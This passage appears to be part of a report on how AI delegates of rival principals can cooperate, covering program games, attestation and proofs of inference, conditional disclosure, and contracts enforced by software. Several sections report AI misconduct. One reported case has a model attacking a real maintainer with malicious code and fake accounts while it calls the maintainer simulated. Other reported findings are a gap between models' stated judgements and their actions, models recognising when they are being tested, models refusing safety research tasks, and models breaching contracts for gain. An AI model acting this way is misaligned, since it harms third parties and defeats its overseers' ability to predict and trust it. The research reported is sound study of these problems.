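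Principals cannot avoid the problem by finding the best program either, because no program does best against every opponent. For any program, someone could write another that cooperates with everyone except that one. The same difficulty arises among programs that judge opponents only by what they can prove about the opponents' behaviour, where Barasz and colleagues had hoped for a better answer. One such program, TrollBot, cooperates only with opponents it can prove would cooperate with a constant defector. Principals can therefore judge a program only against the opponents it is likely to meet, and they may disagree about which those are.

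### Computing costs and agents too large to read

The programs that Critch and colleagues analyse look for proofs by trying every string of characters in alphabetical order, which takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A shorter limit on proof length reduces the computation but makes the programs less reliable. A CUPOD that checks only proofs of up to ten characters will cooperate with a program that always defects, because proving that the program defects takes more than ten characters. Critch and colleagues reply that their theorems do not depend on the search order. If designers put the known proof of cooperation first, two DUPOCs would finish in a fraction of a second. But this ordering helps only with opponents that the designers anticipated, and the search becomes longer the more the programs may differ.

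The computing time that simulation needs is easier to control. Lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.01 gives less away to defectors but lengthens the average chain from 20 programs to 100. That takes little computation if each program is a few lines long, but a great deal if each run is a long task for a large AI model. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) reduces players' payoffs according to the time their programs use, and still obtains a folk theorem. Computing time therefore does not rule out cooperation in principle, though it may use up the gains from cooperation in a particular case.

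The theory's least realistic assumption for current AI systems is that an agent is a short text that others can understand. Paulson compared reading an AI's code to studying an MRI scan, and Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do. Critch and colleagues think their results might extend to agents that do not use formal logic, provided the agents can reason about their own reasoning and the resources it takes, but no one has proved this for neural networks.

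Cooper and colleagues suggest treating the prompt that a person gives to a language model as the program. A prompt is short and readable, but different models can act differently on the same words, so a partner also has to know which model will interpret it. Glass goes further and argues that nobody knows an organisation or an AI by its source code, only by a summary that someone wrote after investigating it. A judge can compare these summaries, which makes cooperation possible among agents that nobody could analyse formally, but the strength of the guarantee depends on the quality of the investigation.

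To simulate a delegate, others need a copy of its network that they can run, though they don't need to understand how it works. Anyone with a copy can also test offers on it until they find the worst terms the delegate would accept. A principal who expects to bargain therefore has a good reason to keep the delegate's code private, even from partners who would cooperate if they could read it.

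## Checking what a counterpart AI is and what it will do

A principal that keeps its delegate's code private still has to give its partners some reason to trust it. The principal in our example would join the common project only for 50 units, which it said it could earn elsewhere. Its partners would like to know which software and weights the delegate is using (weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training and that determine its output). They would also like to know that the principal has no other AI working against the deal, which is harder to prove. It is harder still to prove that the other opportunity exists, and hardest to prove how the delegate will act in situations that nobody has tried.

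### Which software is running

Attestation is evidence from a computer's hardware about the software running on it. It usually works like this:

1. A manufacturer builds a secret signing key into a security chip and publishes a certificate for that key.
2. As the machine starts, the chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software.
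3. A partner sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprints. The random number stops the machine's owner from reusing an old answer.
4. The partner checks the signature against the certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects.

noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a scheme of this kind that Anthropic and Pattern Labs published in June 2025, in which a server releases keys only to a machine whose fingerprints match. Anthropic and Pattern Labs called it just a sketch.

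Attestation needs little extra computation, because the chip only signs fingerprints while the model runs as usual. But, as *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out, partners have to trust the manufacturer's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use. NVIDIA's description of this feature on its H100 chip excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". This exclusion matters a great deal between rivals, because the principal with a reason to cheat may own the building where the chip sits. Partners could insist on a neutral data centre, but then they would have to trust whoever runs it.

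A cryptographic proof of inference does not depend on the chip. Inference means running a trained model, and the proof shows that a particular model produced a particular answer:

1. The principal publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the delegate's weights without revealing them.
2. The model answers a request, and the principal's computers record the intermediate results.
3. The principal's software writes each step of the calculation as an equation that these results must satisfy. It combines the equations so that an error in any of them will almost certainly show up in a test at random points.
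4. A partner runs that test using the commitment, the request, the answer and the proof.

The partner can check the proof with little computation because it runs a few random tests instead of repeating the whole calculation. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, the partner learns nothing else about the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that producing the proof takes much more computation than checking it.

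Costs have fallen quickly. An older system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its running costs. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a rival system that needs 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM for each parameter and token. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process.)

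| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Cost of proving, relative to running the model | About 72 times, or 94 under heavy load | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor core | About 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

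Solberg puts the price of a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, which is trivial for a message that finalizes an important agreement. Proving everything a delegate does would be far too expensive, since proving even 1% of its output at 72 times the running cost would add 72% to the bill.

Song's system saves work by checking only a random sample of the calculation. If a fraction σ of the calculation is wrong, *k* samples will detect this with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^*k*. When half is wrong, 105 samples will almost certainly detect it. But at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. This may be good enough for customers who worry that a provider is secretly using a cheaper model, but a principal who wants to betray its partners might need to change only one word.

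The more thorough systems have gaps too. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, and Solberg notes that a truncated reply passes as a complete, shorter one. Anthropic does not promise that FlashProve's paper, formally verified protocol and working code all match. Sable covers whole replies, but it would leak private weights after about 20,000 proofs. Its proofs apply to an integer-only version of the model, whose first choice of next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time. Partners would have to accept that version as the delegate.

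*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes a further weakness. A zero-knowledge proof shows only that some set of private weights gives the answer, so partners also need to know that the committed weights belong to a model someone has examined. An evaluator could test the delegate and record the commitment to its weights, and the partners could then demand proofs against that commitment.

### What else works for the principal

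A principal could use its verified delegate to sign an agreement and an unverified one to undermine it. Proofs of inference do not prevent this. Song's proof, for example, shows that a provider holds a valid record of one calculation, but does not show what else the provider's machines were doing.

The principal could also deceive its own delegate. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proofs cover a single run of a language model but not the tools an AI agent uses, so a dishonest provider could fake a tool's output. A delegate that read a forged bank statement would repeat the false balance in good faith, and the proof of its answer would still be valid.

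To rule out other AIs, partners would have to account for all the computing power available to the principal. Researchers studying how countries could verify AI treaties have proposed security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. Such methods are also better at finding a huge training run than a small program on a rented server. In addition, a human employee could sabotage a deal without using AI.

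Partners can sometimes settle for less. If the principal's 30 units can move only with a certain key, and a server releases that key only to the attested delegate, no other program can spend them. This protects promises about particular assets, but not promises to refrain from something, such as spying on partners, because any other program or person could break those.

### Private facts

Verifying an AI's software does not show that its principal could really earn 50 elsewhere, but the principal may be able to prove this by opening its records. Economists have found that the possibility of proof is often enough to get people to reveal the truth. A principal who could earn 50 would prove it. One who could earn 45 would then do the same, to avoid being mistaken for someone with a worse alternative, and so on down, until only those with no alternative to prove stay silent. This process, called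 unraveling, can fail if the records also contain information that others could exploit.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates the problem with two countries on the verge of war. Suppose the countries dispute a territory worth 100. Country 1 proposes a division, and if country 2 refuses, they fight and each suffers losses worth 10. Country 2 has a one-in-four chance of having a strong army, which would win 60% of the time. Otherwise its army is weak and would win 20% of the time. Only country 2 knows which it has. War is therefore worth 50 to country 2 if its army is strong and 10 if it is weak.

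Country 1 does better on average by offering 10 than by offering 50. Country 2 would always accept 50, leaving country 1 with 50. If country 1 offers 10, a weak country 2 accepts, leaving country 1 with 90, while a strong one refuses, leading to a war worth 30 to country 1, for an average of 75. So the countries fight whenever country 2 is strong, even though a split of 45 for country 1 and 55 for country 2 would leave both better off than war.

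Country 2 could let inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. Country 1 would not attack a site at random, because it would lose more by hitting the wrong one than it would gain by hitting the right one, but it would attack if it knew the site. It would also offer a strong country 2 only 50, which is no better than war. A strong country 2 therefore refuses inspection and fights.

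Di Giovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each country submits a program, as in the program games of the previous section. Country 2's program reveals everything country 2 knows, but only if country 1's program commits country 1 to the agreed division and to leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise, it reveals nothing. In a larger group, the members who keep to the agreement still share their information with each other, which lets them coordinate a punishment. They hide this information from the member who broke the agreement, because the punishment might not work if that member had it.

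The terms can depend on the facts, so that a strong country 2 gets 55 and a weak one gets 10. A weak country 2 would want to pass as strong, but it cannot fake the disclosure. Without verified disclosure, an agreement has to be incentive compatible, meaning that nobody can gain by lying about what they know. In some bargaining problems, no efficient agreement meets that requirement. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that conditional disclosure removes the requirement. Players can then sustain any achievable outcome that gives each of them at least what they could expect if the others punished them. This includes outcomes that are efficient even after all the facts are known, meaning that no change could help one player without hurting another.

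Two programs that each waited for the other to disclose first would wait forever. Di Giovanni and Clifton avoid this by adapting Oesterheld's simulation method. With the resulting programs, no player can gain more than a small amount by switching to a different one. They consider their theorem an upper limit on cooperation and note that current systems lack the abilities it assumes. Disclosed facts must be true, and the programs must bind the countries that submit them. Otherwise, country 1 could later replace its program and still know where the weak point was.

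### Protecting what a party discloses

The weak point is an example of a general objection to transparency, that others can exploit what a party reveals. This applies to software as well as facts, since a partner with a copy of a delegate's weights could search for wording that misleads the delegate.

Mutual disclosure is one answer, since each side then has something to lose. But the principal with more secrets may risk much more by opening its records.

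The parties could also disclose in stages, each revealing a little more after the other has done so. A party that cheats gains only a small piece of information. This works less well if most of the harm would come from revealing a single fact, such as the location of the weak point. The party that receives the last piece can also cheat without losing any further disclosures.

A mediator can share the useful facts and withhold the dangerous ones. For instance, the inspectors could report only whether the army is strong. A 2026 design for a confidential AI auditor follows this approach. Two organisations, A and B, jointly hire the auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor reads A's data, asks for anything important that seems to be missing, and writes a report for both sides. The operator then deletes A's data from the auditor's servers. Human inspectors could leave a weak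 point out of their report, but they would still remember it.

B still needs to know that A does not control the auditor, and A needs to know that the auditor will not leak or keep A's data. More ambitious versions of the design would use trusted hardware to show both. Verifying one auditor this way may be easier than verifying every delegate, but the designers still consider it technically difficult because the most useful versions would need to be extremely reliable.

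Even a perfectly secure auditor can report only on what it sees. A could forge records, leave some out, or plant text in its files that manipulates the AI reading them. The auditor's answers can also reveal too much. If B may ask whether A would accept 45, then 40, then 35, B will soon know A's lowest price, so the two sides need to limit the questions in advance. And if most auditors run on the same model, they may miss the same problems.

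### From weights to behaviour

Partners would struggle to predict what a delegate would do even if they had its weights and knew all its principal's secrets. A short program like FairBot has its rule written in its code, where partners can read it, but a neural network's response to a cheating partner depends on how billions of numbers combine when it processes a particular input.

Anyone with the weights can run the model and see how it responds to a given input. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^20 possible four-token inputs, so nobody can test them all. A proof of inference does not help, because it certifies an answer the model has already given.

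Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a network. Kahn (2025) reported in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* that Anthropic's researchers said in March 2025 they had made a fundamental breakthrough in understanding how language models form their responses. Explaining how a model arrived at one response is useful, but it is much less than a guarantee about every response it might give.

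Behavioural audits test models in many situations or search records of their past behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, though two of the models often refused safety research tasks. This is reassuring about similar tasks, but weaker evidence about how a delegate would behave when bargaining over something its principal badly wants.

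Searches of past records can miss incidents too. Anthropic checked about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Few partners could search that many transcripts, and they would depend on the principal to hand over complete records.

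### A model whose judgement did not match its conduct

A 2026 investigation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, shows that a model's own answers can predict its behaviour badly. In July, AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Such tests were deliberately permissive, with internet access on and some safety filters off, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

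In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise.

The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. When a model works on a long task, it periodically replaces its earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the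 maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question, and the gap was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

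A partner who interviewed such a delegate before signing an agreement could get all the right answers and still be betrayed, even if the delegate wasn't lying. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they didn't know enough about the training to check this. They also found signs of motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue.

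The researchers then put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models tried in 8% of runs or fewer, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried. GPT-5.5's written reasoning for holding back mostly mentioned practical obstacles, so it might attack if attacking were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models had become better behaved or better at recognising tests.

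GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fake. A model's ability to recognise this is a problem for any method that predicts a delegate's behaviour by running it, including the simulation-based programs of the previous section. The researchers relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers to questions, and had no clear way to verify either.

The study covers only cybersecurity exercises, and a model that attacks a stranger's software to finish a task might still keep an agreement with a business partner. But AISI had full access to the models' reasoning and could rerun the same situation many times, which is more than most partners could expect. Partners who cannot predict a delegate may do better to limit what it can do. For example, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes software that checks each action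 before it takes effect.

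## Contracts that AI systems can enforce

Partners who cannot predict what a delegate will do can still use a contract to change what its principal gains from a betrayal. The contract attaches a consequence to an action, so the partners only need to find out whether the action took place. This is usually easier than working out what happens inside a neural network.

In the common project, a fine of 20 outweighs the 15 units that a principal gains by keeping its 30. If a contract makes each free rider pay this fine half to each partner, the payoffs become:

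| How many of the other two invest | Payoff from investing | Payoff from keeping the 30 units |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 45 | 40 |
| One | 40 | 35 |
| Neither | 35 | 30 |

Investing now leaves a principal 5 units better off in every row. A principal may receive fines from its partners, but it receives the same amount whether or not it invests, so only its own fine affects its choice. Any fine above 15 therefore makes investing best for each principal, whatever the others do. If the contract takes effect only when all three accept it, each also has good reason to sign, because it gets 45 units with the contract and 30 without it. If the contract could go ahead without one of them, that principal might prefer to stay out.

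The partners must also be likely enough to collect the fine. The fine multiplied by the chance of collecting it must exceed 15, so a fine of 20 works only if that chance is above 75%. A lone free rider ends with 60 units, so even a fine of all 60 would fail if the chance were 25% or less.

### Courts, automatic payments and blocked actions

The partners could leave the fine to a court. After a breach they would sue, and a judge would hear the evidence, interpret the contract and order the free rider to pay. Courts can handle situations the partners did not foresee, but they are slow, and they need a defendant they can find and assets they can seize. Ciliberto and colleagues add that compensation cannot undo every harm. For example, money cannot make a leaked secret private again.

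A smart contract can collect a fine without a judge. It is a program on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers keep, and it moves digital money as soon as a specified event appears in the record. This makes payment fast and predictable. But the program can only take money it controls, so a principal who owns only the 30 units cannot deposit 20 and still invest all 30.

The principals could instead hand all their units to software that can release them only to the project. The software would prevent a breach, so nobody would have to punish one. This can also protect things that money cannot replace, but it does not allow exceptions that nobody foresaw when signing the contract.

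### Contracts between learning agents

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) studied automatic payments between agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. The contract specifies payments between the agents that depend on what happens in the game they are playing, and may include a payment at signing. The agents can still act as they like after signing, but the payments change their rewards.

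Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the agents can observe everything in the game and can write sufficiently detailed contracts, they will achieve the highest possible total reward. This holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each agent's plan is its best choice at every point in the game, so nobody relies on a threat they would not carry out. The argument is easy to follow in the common project:

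1. Each principal gets 30 without a contract, so none will accept less.
2. The project yields at most 135, so the proposer can get at most 135 − 60 = 75.
3. The proposer can get all 75 with a contract that fines anyone who fails to invest and also charges each partner 15 units for taking part.
4. No other kind of outcome pays the proposer more, so it proposes such a contract and everyone invests.

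The partners end with 30 each, the same as they would have had without a contract, and the proposer takes all 45 units of gain. This happens because the theorem's solution to enforcement relies partly on giving one agent all the bargaining power. Christoffersen and colleagues recognise that this may be unfair. Designers could limit the size of the payments, but that might reduce the total payoff. Letting several agents make proposals can also reduce it, because an agent may use its own contract to improve what it would get by rejecting someone else's.

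The researchers also trained groups of two, four and eight agents on five games. In one of them, Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean, but they earn nothing for cleaning it. Agents trained separately did badly, and so did agents who could give each other gifts, because the gifts were voluntary and didn't bind anyone. With contracts, agents could commit to rewarding each other for each piece of waste removed.

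Ordinary training was enough for simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In harder games, the agents first had to practise under randomly chosen contracts and only then learn which to propose or accept. In almost every version of the three most complex games, agents trained this way earned at least as much in total as a single controller trained to run all of them. They sometimes earned more, because the number of joint actions the controller had to search grows exponentially with the number of agents. This is encouraging for coalitions, although a better-trained controller should at least match the separate agents.

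The agents' task was easier because the researchers designed each type of contract and left the agents only one number to choose. Enforcement was also perfect, since the payments were part of the agents' rewards and an agent could not refuse to pay.

### Language models that write their own contracts

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let language models negotiate the terms. Their test, CT-Bench, is a game in which two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a 16-square board and try to reach the opposite corner. Those two corners are green, and the other squares are half red and half blue. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of its colour. Red has 14 red chips, Blue has 14 blue chips, and each also has two green ones. A player who finishes gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left, and one who doesn't gets nothing. The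 shortest route takes six moves, so each player can score 70 by taking it and spending a chip on every move.

In the main version, players cannot swap chips directly. Instead, they promise to supply chips for some of each other's future moves, and they can break those promises. A player that already has what it needs may therefore refuse to help its partner.

The test uses 80 boards. On 20 independent boards, each player can finish alone. On 20 mutually dependent boards, each needs exactly two chips from the other. On 40 asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs Red's help.

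Before moving, the players have up to eight turns of conversation to agree on a contract. Wyse and colleagues compared three designs, each of which uses a language model, Qwen-3-235B, as a judge:

- In a coded contract, the players agree who will pay for which squares. The judge turns this into a short structured file that both players must approve. Software then transfers the chips automatically, and a player who has run out of promised chips scores zero.
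- In a conversational contract, the players also agree on squares, but the only record is their conversation. The judge rereads it at every turn and decides whether it covers the proposed move. If so, the chip moves automatically.
- In a points contract, each player can promise the other up to 20 of its points if it finishes. Software transfers them at the end.

Six models each played against a copy of themselves: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models. All date from 2025. The researchers told them to be selfish and gave them the best route for each player, so the test was mainly about bargaining. These were the average results:

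| Contract | Share of the maximum joint score | Games in which both finished | Asymmetric boards on which both beat their best score without interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 0% |
| Coded | 89% | 79% | 6% |
| Conversational | 75% | 57% | 9% |
| Points | 78% | 62% | 10% |

Contracts had little room to improve results on independent boards. On mutually dependent boards, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded one and only 46% with a conversational one. On asymmetric boards, coded contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to Red's. A stronger party that gains nothing from a contract has no selfish reason to sign it. The models rarely found deals that rewarded Red for its help, although such deals were possible.

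The judge's errors don't explain why conversational contracts failed. Wyse and colleagues found only three mistakes among the 1,155 moves it approved, all involving a nearby square, though this excludes moves it wrongly refused. The contracts also covered about as many squares as the coded ones, roughly 1.3 per player. But each player needed two chips from the other, so they still had to make deals during the game. Players with conversational contracts accepted half as many of these deals as players with coded ones. When they declined a deal, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% for coded contracts. The models apparently assumed that the conversation had settled more than it had.

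Coded contracts helped most when players had to rely on promises. In another version of the game, where players swapped chips on the spot, coded contracts raised the joint score only from 81% to 84% of the maximum. Enforcement also helped when different models played each other. On mutually dependent boards without contracts, Qwen-3-30B kept only 6 of 102 promises to GPT-4.1 when it played Red. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With coded contracts, even Qwen gained, as its average rose to 65.2 and GPT-4.1's rose to 48.5.

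The form of the contract affected how the players divided the gains. In 39% of points contracts on asymmetric boards, only one player received any points, whereas 49% of the coded contracts assigned each player the same number of squares. What the players could see also affected the division. GPT-4.1, playing Red on asymmetric boards, negotiated a net 12.9 points when both players could see each other's position and chips, but only 5.1 when neither could.

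The models sometimes misjudged their own position. In one negotiation on a mutually dependent board, GPT-4.1 as Blue wrongly insisted that it could finish alone, and its partner agreed. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes. The test also involved only two players, and every model except GPT-4.1 played each board only once.

### Keeping a contract without enforcement

Software carried out the CT-Bench contracts. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models would keep a contract that nobody enforced. In their main scenario, a customer and a caterer negotiate for up to 50 rounds over prices, payments and deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup. They then carry out the contract over 11 weeks that alternate between payment and production. Ingredient prices may change, and food may spoil or fail to arrive.

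To judge the contracts, Sajja and colleagues imagined two ideal parties. Each keeps to the terms as long as the other does, earns as much as it can within them, and protects itself after seeing a breach. A contract's value to each party is what that party would earn on average if both behaved this way. A contract should leave both better off than no deal, and the ideal parties should be able to fulfil it at least 95% of the time despite bad luck.

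Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in every pairing and role, and reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. About 85% of the contracts benefited both parties, and 77% met the 95% standard. The models did well in settings with no randomness, but in one highly uncertain setting, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average.

A simple negotiating program did better. Each side starts with an ambitious target and lowers it as the deadline approaches. It accepts any offer that meets its current target, and otherwise randomly changes the other side's last offer until the result meets that target. It shares no private information and relies on crude estimates, such as the customer's assumption that every promised dish will arrive. Even so, the program found contracts that benefited both sides in the uncertain setting. The comparison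 somewhat favors the program, because Sajja and colleagues took its best results over many targets but averaged three attempts for each pair of models.

The models then carried out 180 prepared contracts with programmed partners, to test whether they would keep their word. Some partners complied as long as the model did. Against these partners, the models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90% of its games as the customer, typically by withholding the final payment after receiving all the food. It ended with 366 units of value on average, compared with 344 for a customer that kept its word. In one case, Claude Opus 5 as the caterer delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then deliberately stopped.

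Breaches stayed common when the contracts were easier to fulfil, so difficulty was not the main cause. The researchers had told the models only to maximise their payoff. When the researchers told them not to break a contract first, or told them that the parties would deal with each other again, the models broke contracts in only 2.8% to 13.1% of games, but they usually earned less.

A delegate that withholds the last payment is arguably well aligned with a principal who wants only money. Instructions forbidding this would help, but the principal who writes them benefits from the breach. The other party needs protection that this principal cannot remove, such as a fine larger than the gain or a payment already held by a third party.

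### A contract that checks every action

Ciliberto and colleagues designed Proof-Carrying Contracts to prevent breaches. In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and get a visa. The agency's agent may spend at most 2,000 euros including fees, may send the passport only to the designated consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agency receives 300 euros if its agent succeeds.

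The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls everything the agent can do to the outside world:

1. Before signing, both parties use attestation to check that the Airlock is running the expected software. The Airlock takes custody of the passport and the 300 euros. Money held in this way until someone completes a job is in escrow.
2. The agent chooses an action, such as booking a hotel, and submits it with a mathematical proof that the action will keep every clause true. It writes the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.
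3. The Airlock itself writes the exact statement that the proof must establish. The statement covers every result the action might have and everything relevant that the agent cannot see.
4. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the action. If not, nothing happens except that the agent learns the reason and can try something else.
5. Once all three nights are booked and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent submits a proof of this and the Airlock pays the agency. The family cannot veto the payment. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the family.

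Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an untrustworthy agent that first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again in the hope of a better one, but the Airlock has recorded the first answer and returns it. The agent then books a hotel rated 8 for 900 euros, which leaves 1,100 euros for everything else. Later, it receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a different address. The agent tries to obey, but it cannot send the passport because it cannot prove that the address is the consulate's.

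The Airlock examines only the action, so it doesn't need to detect the commission or recognise the email as a trick. The untrusted agent has to find the proof, which can be hard, but the Airlock can check it easily. The design also suits principals who refuse to reveal their delegates' code, because the parties inspect the Airlock instead of each other's AI.

### What the proof covers

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that every clause holds at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, including while an action is under way. This is true for any agent, even a malicious one, and for any series of requests. The Airlock pays out only if the goal was met when payment began. If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock begins either payment or termination by then.

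These guarantees depend on assumptions about everything except the agent's character:

| What the parties must trust | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets through a booking that breaks the budget |
| The Airlock runs as designed | Someone substitutes another hotel after the check |
| The Airlock's own actions keep to the contract | It starts the refund too late |
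| The descriptions of the tools cover everything that can happen | A hotel adds a fee that its description rules out |
| The records remain true | The Airlock counts a cancelled room as a confirmed one |
| The agent has no other way to act | It reaches the passport file through a security flaw |
| The clauses express what the parties want | The bookings satisfy every clause but make a useless trip |

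The theorem does not guarantee that the trip will happen, because an agent that finds no valid proofs will comply fully with the contract but achieve nothing. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often agents can find proofs in time, or what resources this would take on real tasks.

They also cover only one agent under one contract, and leave to a second paper the case where several agents act on shared resources. In the common project, three delegates would act on a shared fund. Blocking a breach might still be simple there, since software would only have to release three sums of money together. But a coalition that wanted to run a complicated business under such contracts would need results that do not yet exist.

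### Cases that the contract leaves out

Enforcement cannot make up for important omissions in a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that human contracts are usually incomplete, and perhaps always must be, because they do not specify what each party should do in every situation. They compare this to the gap between the reward that designers give an AI and what people actually value. Human contracts work as well as they do partly because a structure outside the document supports them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can use such a structure as people do.

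Software that enforces only the written terms lacks this support. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel, but not that their dates and destinations match. Similarly, the formal goal of their own travel contract requires a suitable hotel for each night, but the family could end up in a different hotel every night. A human travel agent would probably ask about this.

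Parties can add clauses for things that might go wrong, but the models in the catering study by Sajja and colleagues did not do this unprompted. For instance, their contracts could have reduced the payment if the caterer delivered less than agreed, or allowed the caterer to substitute another dish. When the researchers encouraged such clauses, the models included more of them, but the contracts improved only slightly. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using other AI agents to search for outcomes that satisfy every clause but that nobody would want, and showing these to the parties before they sign.

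### Unrecorded facts and matters of judgement

A contract can only depend on facts that its enforcer can learn. Software can check whether 30 units reached the project's account, but it may be unable to check whether a partner worked hard or shared its best ideas. Even a clear record may prove less than it seems to. For example, a hotel's confirmation shows that it accepted a booking, but not that the room is still available. The theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that everyone can observe everything.

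Some clauses depend on judgement, such as whether a hotel suits a family. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an expert to judge these, either a person or an AI model with a fixed prompt, and the contract treats the expert's recorded answer as true. The Airlock can prove that the expert rated a hotel 8, but not that the hotel is good. A hotel could also write its description to get a higher rating from an AI expert. To make this harder, the parties can test the expert on difficult cases, control what evidence it sees and limit repeated requests.

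An AI expert of this kind is a simple form of automated arbitration, in which software settles disputes. The judge in CT-Bench was accurate, but it only had to decide whether an agreement covered a particular square, and the players could not argue their case or mislead it. Disputes between powerful principals would involve vague terms, contested facts and parties with strong reasons to manipulate the arbitrator. Sajja and colleagues leave arbitration to future work.

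### Changing the terms

Neither CT-Bench nor the catering study let the parties renegotiate a contract after agreeing to it, though in practice they may want to. Suppose that after signing, one of the three principals really does find a business in which its 30 units would earn 50. If it leaves the project, it gets those 50 units plus 30 from its share of what the other two produce. Each of the other two gets 30 instead of 45. The total rises from 135 to 140, so all three could be better off if the leaver compensated its partners.

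A fine of 30, split between the partners, would achieve nearly this without any new negotiation. The leaver would end with 50 instead of 45, and each partner would still have 45. An ordinary free rider would end with only 30, so the fine would still deter free riding. Economists call this kind of departure an efficient breach. Software that locked the money into the project would prevent it, which is a disadvantage of blocking actions instead of charging for them.

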